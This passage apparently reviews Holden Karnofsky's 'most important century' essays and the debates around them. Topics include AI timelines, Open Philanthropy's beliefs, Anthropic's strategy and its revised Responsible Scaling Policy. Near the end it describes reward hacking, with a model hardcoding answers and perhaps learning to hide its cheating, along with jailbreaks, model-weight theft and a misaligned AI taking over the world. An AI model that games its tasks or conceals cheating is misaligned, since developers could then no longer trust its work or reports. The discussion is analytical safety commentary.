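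Alexander thinks the method was sound and the result was wrong because of one bad number. He grants that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI before 2050, but says the new paradigm Yudkowsky predicted has not appeared, because progress has still come mostly from more computation and better use of it. One critic replied that it had appeared. Since about 2024, models have improved by doing more computation while answering questions as well as during training. GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times the training computation of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander thinks this change is real but too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude.

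The same critic was appalled that nematode worms supplied over 90% of the computation in Cotra's evolutionary estimate. The critic argued that the thinking of individual worms has no obvious bearing on how humans evolved, and that a method that produces such an estimate gives little reason to trust the others averaged with it. Alexander answered that the extreme estimates cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized model that learns tasks lasting hours to days, barely changes the forecast date.

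That shows the average is stable, but it could still be wrong. The data support the trends Cotra projected, except the one for algorithms. But nobody knows whether she was right about how much computation transformative AI requires, and the corrected date of 2030 assumes she was. Alexander notes that 2030 agrees with current opinion, but this is weak confirmation because many current forecasters learned to think about the subject partly from her report.

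### What Open Philanthropy believed

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, posted in late 2025, Yudkowsky extended his criticism from the report to Open Philanthropy itself. He argued that the foundation had expected AGI in about 30 years, had put the chance that it would ruin humanity at 10% or less, and had let these views control its funding at the expense of views he considered saner. He invited insiders to prove him wrong, but only with evidence that people who thought the danger nearer or greater had directed substantial money, or had the foundation's reputation behind them, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. He did not count conceding a 10% chance of AGI by 2036, which he compared to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking ship telling the passengers that there is a 10% chance the ship will take on enough water to sink as early as next week.

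A researcher who had worked at a centre funded by Open Philanthropy agreed with his description of the foundation's beliefs around 2020, but doubted that those beliefs had made much difference to its technical grants. The researcher argued that people working on safety tend to plan for early AI, whatever date they consider most likely, because they can have the most influence if it comes early. Staff had also declined to tell grantees what they believed, for fear that the grantees would adapt their views. An engineer on Davidson's report, which gave earlier dates than Cotra's, added that its basic model existed by December 2021 and that the report was essentially finished before ChatGPT was released, although it came out two months afterwards.

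Karnofsky's published odds fit the first part of Yudkowsky's account, since his even-odds date was five years later than Cotra's. The claim about money is harder to judge. The researcher pointed out that a modest chance of AGI within twenty years had been enough for Open Philanthropy to put a lot of effort into preparing for it, at a time when most people thought it was a long way off. But none of these replies includes the evidence Yudkowsky had asked for, a large grant made by someone who expected AI much sooner than the foundation did.

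### The last one percent

Karnofsky himself thought the series was weakest on a different point, its assumption that AI would automate research completely. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, published on 28 October 2021, he wrote that if AI could do only 99% of the work, the last 1% might hold everything up. AI systems might propose experiments without being able to run them, or run them and then have to wait for a regulator's permission.

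If the steps of research happen one after another, and AI does a share *a* of the work instantly while the rest takes as long as before, research speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*). Automating 90% of the work makes research 10 times as fast, which is enough for a century of progress in a decade. Automating 99% makes it 100 times as fast. Karnofsky's figure of 100,000 years of progress in ten years is a 10,000-fold speed-up, which would require automating 99.99%. The objection therefore weakens his most dramatic figures more than the claim that AI could transform the world.

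The last tasks limit growth more when other work can't easily replace them. Economists measure how easily it can by the elasticity of substitution. If AI makes 99% of tasks a million times as productive, output in a standard model rises only about 100-fold with an elasticity of one half, because the remaining tasks are hard to do without. With an elasticity of one, it rises about 870,000-fold. Someone who expects explosive growth can argue that people will move into the remaining tasks, and that high wages there will give companies a reason to automate those tasks or find a way around them. A sceptic can answer that as some things get cheap, the slow and costly ones take up more of the economy. Some delays also have little to do with labour, since hiring more researchers won't make a five-year clinical trial finish in a month.

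Karnofsky largely accepted the objection. He also saw that it affected the expert surveys he had cited, which asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, because the respondents might have had something less complete in mind. But he thought that fully automating a few activities would be enough. If AI could keep improving computers, solar panels, robots for mining and manufacturing, and space probes, energy, materials and computing power could grow explosively while much of the economy still depended on people.

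This is a smaller requirement, but it moves the bottleneck to mines and factories, which take time to build and usually need approval. Karnofsky admitted that he had not shown how AI would get past such obstacles. He expected further research to support him, partly because of conversations with people he thought well informed. He acknowledged that this was less satisfying than a detailed account of what AI could automate.

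### Is the claim too vague?

The series became a common recommendation for people new to AI risk, which is one reason Spencer Becker-Kahn published a long attack on it in 2023. He had first read drafts of the essays at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and was surprised that so many clever people there accepted such an unusual view on such informal arguments. He objected that Karnofsky never explains how to measure the importance of a century, so nobody can compare two centuries or show that this one fails the test. Karnofsky writes that this "could" be the most important century, and only later puts the chance at 15–30%, "in one sense or another". Becker-Kahn argued that readers can accept a vague claim when they would reject most of the precise versions of it. He also thought that Karnofsky's constant warnings about how wild his claims sound disarmed readers' scepticism in advance.

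Some commenters defended Karnofsky. One pointed out that he had spoken of examining strange ideas as rigorously as possible, but had not promised that his blog posts would meet that standard. Another wanted Becker-Kahn to construct the best version of the argument and refute that. A third replied that constructing it was Karnofsky's job.

One of Becker-Kahn's objections is that Karnofsky treats a galactic civilization that begins in 100,000 years as much the same as one that begins this century. This objection fails because Karnofsky was answering people who refuse to believe that they live at a special time, and they would be living at one in either case. The complaint about definitions is harder to dismiss. Karnofsky wrote that he would still consider the series importantly right if his general picture was right but this century was not the most important one. It is therefore hard to say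 what would refute his claims, except those about dates, for which he gave numbers.

*Why this isn't the most important century*, an essay written for a prize in July 2022, argues that every century since the Enlightenment has been the most important so far, and that people can always depart from the course their ancestors set. A commenter found the title claim true but empty, because whatever people should be attending to now is the most important thing to them. The essay's argument works only if later generations can still change course. Lock-in would prevent that, and the essay mentions this worry without refuting it.

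The economist Tyler Cowen disagreed with Karnofsky about where the danger lies. Karnofsky had emailed him in March 2022 that every way of running biological anchors pointed to transformative AI this century. The email simplified a forecast that left about a 20% chance that transformative AI would not arrive by 2100. When the researcher Matthew Barnett criticized the email on Twitter, Karnofsky replied in *Replies to Ancient Tweets* that most of their disagreements arose because he had kept the email so short.

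That August, in *Which is the hingy-est century?*, Cowen wrote that he considered war a greater threat to civilization than AGI. He thought a hugely destructive war was unlikely in any given year but bound to come eventually, and he expected it to leave the survivors poor, badly governed and less able to deal with later dangers. The decisive century would be the one in which that war came or became inevitable, and he saw no strong reason to think it would be this one. If the risk were 0.1% a year, for example, there would be about a 10% chance of such a war within a century and a 63% chance within a thousand years. If peace lasts, the decisive period may already be over, and Cowen suggested it could have been the late twentieth century, or the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries in Britain.

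Cowen took the danger of war as given and did not argue against Karnofsky's forecast. A constant risk of war would not set this century apart, but AI that greatly raised or lowered that risk would. Cowen thought strong AI might prolong the peace but did not claim to know.

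## What he advised, from 2021 to 2026

Karnofsky's best argument against devoting one's life to the most important century was that the "so what" was "under-baked", as he told Wiblin near the end of the 80,000 Hours interview. People could accept his whole case and still not know what to do about it, and this had made him hesitate to publish the series more than anything else had.

Technical research on AI alignment was the closest thing he knew to a robustly good action, meaning one that looks helpful under most views of how AI will develop. Open Philanthropy funded a lot of it. But much of the research was very theoretical or studied systems that were not yet very capable, and he could not say that any of it was making people noticeably safer. He would say only that his favourite projects might help.

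Other ideas could do great harm. Some people concluded from the hypothesis that the United States must build advanced AI before China did. Karnofsky thought they might be right, but he also thought a race might be how things would get out of control. People might found a galactic civilization before discussing what it should be like or learning to make AI do what they wanted.

### Four outcomes, from worst to best

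When Wiblin asked how people could steer AI in a good direction, Karnofsky ranked the ways things might go, starting with the worst:

1. A misaligned AI runs the world in pursuit of goals that nobody meant to give it.
2. People race each other desperately to control as much of the future civilization as they can.
3. People negotiate and try to reach a peaceful agreement.
4. People negotiate in good faith and take their time to reflect on what they want, which the philosopher Toby Ord calls the "long reflection" in his book *The Precipice*.

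Alignment research might prevent the worst outcome. To turn a race into an agreement, Karnofsky suggested working on international cooperation, or on getting sane, well-informed people into positions where they would make the key decisions.

A government cannot tell from the ranking whether to speed up. A few weeks after the episode, in *How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021), Karnofsky contrasted a "caution" frame with a "competition" frame, in which the main worry is that people with questionable values will gain too much influence. He suspected that people overrate the competition frame because it gives them something to do at once. The right weight for each frame depends mostly on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, the winner's values matter a great deal, but if it is very hard, it hardly matters who wins the race, because the winner will probably lose control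 of the AI.

Karnofsky also tentatively suggested that nobody should be allowed to build really huge AI models, or that there should at least be a stigma against it, until the builders could explain why the models would not lead to something terrible and had a plan for governing them. He said the idea needed a lot more work. Much of his work since 2023 has been on versions of it.

### Vigilance instead of action

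Karnofsky thought many people could reasonably ignore the subject. He did not want the whole effective altruism community, or even all of Open Philanthropy, to make the same bet. Some people would have to sacrifice a lot to take it up and were already excellent at something they loved. He thought it completely reasonable for them to carry on and offer to help in ten years, when they would have better skills and somebody might know what help was needed. But he said it would be a massive mistake for humanity if everyone ignored the subject.

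The last essay of the series, *Call to Vigilance*, gives similar advice to readers who were convinced. Karnofsky wrote it in place of the usual call to action, and asked them to take whatever robustly good actions they could and otherwise to put themselves in a better position to act when the time came. He suggested learning about AI, policy and national security, moving towards relevant careers, and meeting other people who cared about the problem. Readers could also fill in a form describing their skills so that he and his colleagues could find them later.

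This is a sensible answer to panic, because frightened people may seize on the first thing that looks like action, possibly a race, and then feel they have done their duty. It also gives people who feel helpless something to do that doesn't depend on knowing how AI will turn out. And it can guide some choices, such as when someone has equally attractive job offers in technology policy and farm policy and should take the one in technology policy.

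But his advice doesn't help with the choices that mattered most, such as whether to join an AI company or whether to support faster or slower development. It postpones them, which is wise only if better information arrives in time. Cotra's dates seemed to leave plenty of time. But if transformative AI arrives in 2030, as her method suggests with corrected inputs, someone who spent ten years preparing from 2021 would return to those choices a year too late.

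### Building aptitudes

Karnofsky gave fuller career advice in the second half of the conversation, episode 110. He advised people at the start of a career to pick an aptitude, a kind of work they might become very good at, rather than aim at a particular job, because he thought most people wrongly predict where they will be working in ten years. They should then find out whether they can become very good at that kind of work. His examples of aptitudes included running organizations, research, communication, government work, software engineering and information security.

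Karnofsky imagined two project managers. The first hopes to learn skills that will lead to a job at an effective altruist organization. The second just wants to find out how good a project manager she can become. After a year, she can ask whether she is getting promoted, whether her colleagues think well of her and whether she could keep the work up. If the answers are bad, she tries another aptitude. Twenty years later, effective altruist organizations have all the project managers they need, and the first manager's plan has failed. But an AI lab outside the movement has an odd new job that calls for a good manager, and the second can do it.

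Karnofsky advised people in unrelated careers to build up savings and keep in touch with others who work on the problem, so that they would be willing to take a relevant job even if it paid far less and meant moving to another city. He thought that a successful person who was ready to switch could expect to do more good than someone struggling to keep a job that effective altruists admire.

The advice suits a time when nobody knows which jobs will matter. Talented people who followed it would do roughly what they would have done anyway, so it is hard to see how it could turn out to be wrong. One example also runs for twenty years, which depends on there being that much time left.

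### From vigilance to well-scoped work

Early in 2023, Karnofsky published separate guides on his blog, Cold Takes, for people with an audience, job seekers, AI companies and governments. *What AI companies can do today to help* (2023) starts from the premise that the major companies can increase or reduce the risk of a global catastrophe. In *How major governments can help with the most important century* (2023), he thought governments could be crucial in the long run but that it was probably best to proceed with caution.

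That year he also had a playbook with four parts. One was alignment research, and the other three were as follows:

- Standards and monitoring would establish which models are too dangerous to build or release, and check that companies comply.
- A careful AI lab would be successful enough to influence the industry while giving priority to safety.
- Information security would stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and running it without the developer's safeguards.

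He worked on standards with METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Together they promoted responsible scaling policies, in which a company says what protections it needs before its models reach a given level of ability. For example, if a model could help a random person make a biological weapon, the company would have to make the model hard to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring its restrictions. These policies were a more definite version of his 2021 idea about assurances, and several leading companies adopted such policies.

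Karnofsky and Wiblin recorded *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* in July 2025, and 80,000 Hours released it that October. Karnofsky called the question of what to do the "lamest part" of his series. For years, he said, people in AI safety had mostly theorized or tried to persuade others to care, and could not tell whether any of it worked. Now they could get a job with a manager and a definite task, and find out whether they had succeeded. He listed 39 projects he wanted to see, on subjects including computer security, pandemic preparedness and the welfare of AI systems. Organizations needed lawyers, policy experts and operations staff as well as researchers, he said.

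One of his examples was "reward hacking", in which a model gets credit for a task without doing it. A model asked to write a program, for instance, may just type in the answers the program is supposed to calculate. Researchers had found that it apparently helps somewhat to tell a model during training that such tricks are fine, and to tell it the opposite once it is in use. Training then no longer rewards the model for doing something it has learned its developers dislike.

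A team can try this and count how often the model still cheats. Karnofsky admitted the count might also fall because the model had learned to hide its cheating, although he thought current models were unreliable enough for researchers to put some limits on that. So a team can know it has completed its task without knowing how much safer it has made anyone. In 2021 he could not claim that alignment research had any noticeable effect on safety. In 2025 he claimed a big effect for Anthropic's safeguards against the misuse of AI to make biological and chemical weapons. For misalignment, he said nobody could see big effects yet because current models were not that dangerous.

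He still told people to choose by personal fit among jobs that seemed about equally useful, and it scared him when people forced themselves into work they hated. But he had become more demanding, and now called it "insane" not to have tried to get a job in AI safety. He said people should at least take a look. Those who had spent the previous four years preparing, as *Call to Vigilance* recommended, were well placed to follow this advice.

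### The dispute over Anthropic

Karnofsky had joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is its president. In the 2025 interview, Wiblin put the family's stake in the company at tens or possibly hundreds of millions of dollars. The stake is probably worth much more now, since *Inside the cult of Anthropic* (d'Ancona, 2026) puts the company's public offering at a trillion dollars. Karnofsky told Wiblin that he did not care about the money but that nobody should take his word for it. The conflict of interest was one of his reasons for joining, because a nonprofit's great advantage is its neutrality and he would not have seemed neutral anywhere.

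He advises the company on preparing for the risks of advanced AI. Carlsmith, who had led Open Philanthropy's Worldview Investigations team, followed him that November to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

Karnofsky argued that a company with some of the best models can reduce risk in ways that outsiders can't. It can develop safety measures cheap enough for its rivals to copy. If its reputation for responsibility attracts talented staff, rivals have to become more responsible to compete for them. It can also tell the public what the most powerful models do.

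He compared this with Open Philanthropy's work on farm animals. Advocates pressed grocers and fast-food chains to buy only cage-free eggs instead of waiting for governments to ban factory farming. The change cost little and protests were embarrassing, so many companies pledged to make it. Perhaps half or more have kept their pledges. The campaign improved conditions without making them good, and Karnofsky was content with that. But he thought nobody could get the risk from AI really low without government policy.

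Karnofsky disagreed with the many people who think it is simply wrong to join a race that may end in disaster. They tend to see AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would prefer that all slowed down rather than all raced, but each gains by racing whatever the others do. He thought too many of the players had no wish to slow down, and that if Anthropic withdrew, they would celebrate and try to hire its staff. He expected that if everyone who shared his fears left the AI companies, progress would slow only slightly and would be in the hands of people who worried less. He did not like the pace, and told Wiblin that if everyone thought as he did, the world would probably pause AI development.

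Criticism of Anthropic continued in November 2026. D'Ancona argues that the company makes pious claims about averting an apocalypse while its growth and the pace of the technology bring one closer. CA23 (2026) gives a more detailed criticism in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, posted on the forum LessWrong. CA23 thinks the company's real plan is to race to the most capable AI it believes it can control, then pause and use its lead to do alignment research. After that it would let AI improve itself further and gamble on a "pivotal act", a single step decisive enough to make the world safe. CA23 grants that few other plans are as fully worked out, that commercial success brings political influence and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. But CA23 calls the strategy deeply flawed, partly because Anthropic's lead is likely to be less than a month.

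A short lead would be a serious problem for any plan of this sort. Karnofsky has said that a few months with AI of roughly human ability could yield millions of person-years of work. Even if a single month yielded a million, the bottleneck he conceded in 2021, the last 1% of the work, could hold up alignment research too.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, takes the middle position that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough. He was unimpressed by a leaked draft of an AI bill from Anthropic, which would have overridden so much state law that he was not sure it was better than no bill. Political influence counts in the company's favour only if it uses that influence well, and Karnofsky declined to judge its policy work in 2025 because he was not on the policy team.

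### Dropping the promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026). Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year and led the work on it. He gave his own reasons the same day in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

The biggest change was that Anthropic no longer implied that it would pause by itself if it could not make its models safe. Most readers understood the old policy to require protection even against hackers working for governments once models became capable enough. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach that point within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have the protection ready by then without stopping development, possibly for years, or slowing it almost as much. The rule also gave staff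 a strong incentive to conclude that their models were still below the threshold. He did not think they had made any unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure.

He also doubted that a pause would persuade anyone. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards because it could no longer show that its models posed a low risk of helping people make weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that pauses at this point gives up its position without being able to prove there is any danger.

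The new policy separates what the whole industry should do from what Anthropic will do alone. Anthropic publishes a "roadmap" of safety goals that it thinks it can reach, and reports on how dangerous its models are. Karnofsky compared setting reachable goals to running, where he gets a faster time by trying for a personal record than for a world record. The old policy had worked best when its goals were within reach. He credited that policy with getting many departments to cooperate on making the models harder to jailbreak, though he was not sure that this had been worth the effort.

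In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous. He noted that Karnofsky had not been at the company when it made them. Karnofsky replied to such complaints that the policy had always allowed revisions, but conceded that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. One commenter had expected the broken commitments and was more troubled by what looked like Karnofsky shirking responsibility for government regulation.

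Karnofsky is right that a company has a reason not to find danger if finding it means shutting down. But GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports another of Anthropic's arguments, that less responsible developers could take the lead if it slowed down alone. That argument would justify releasing almost anything as long as such developers exist. Anthropic now has to explain itself in a public report if it goes ahead with a high-risk system, which is a much weaker check than a promise to stop. Karnofsky still thinks that pausing alone could be right in some circumstances. He told Wiblin that he would want to stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. His fuller account of the circumstances is in a private document, so nobody outside can hold him or the company to it.

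His 2021 idea remains as a recommendation for the whole industry. He would like developers to have to make a case that their systems are safe, somewhat as drug companies do. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July still opened with industry-wide recommendations.

The Next Web reported that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Four days later Jared Kaplan, to whom Karnofsky reported at Anthropic in 2025, offered to collaborate but argued that OpenAI's suggested measure, how well a model predicts text, was easy to game. The proposal is some evidence against Karnofsky's view that the race is not a coordination problem, since a leading rival now says it would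 accept limits if others did. Karnofsky had told Wiblin that he would be embarrassed if everyone turned out to secretly wish they could slow down. But he was thinking of people like Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg and of developers in China, and OpenAI's proposal does not show that any of them would agree.
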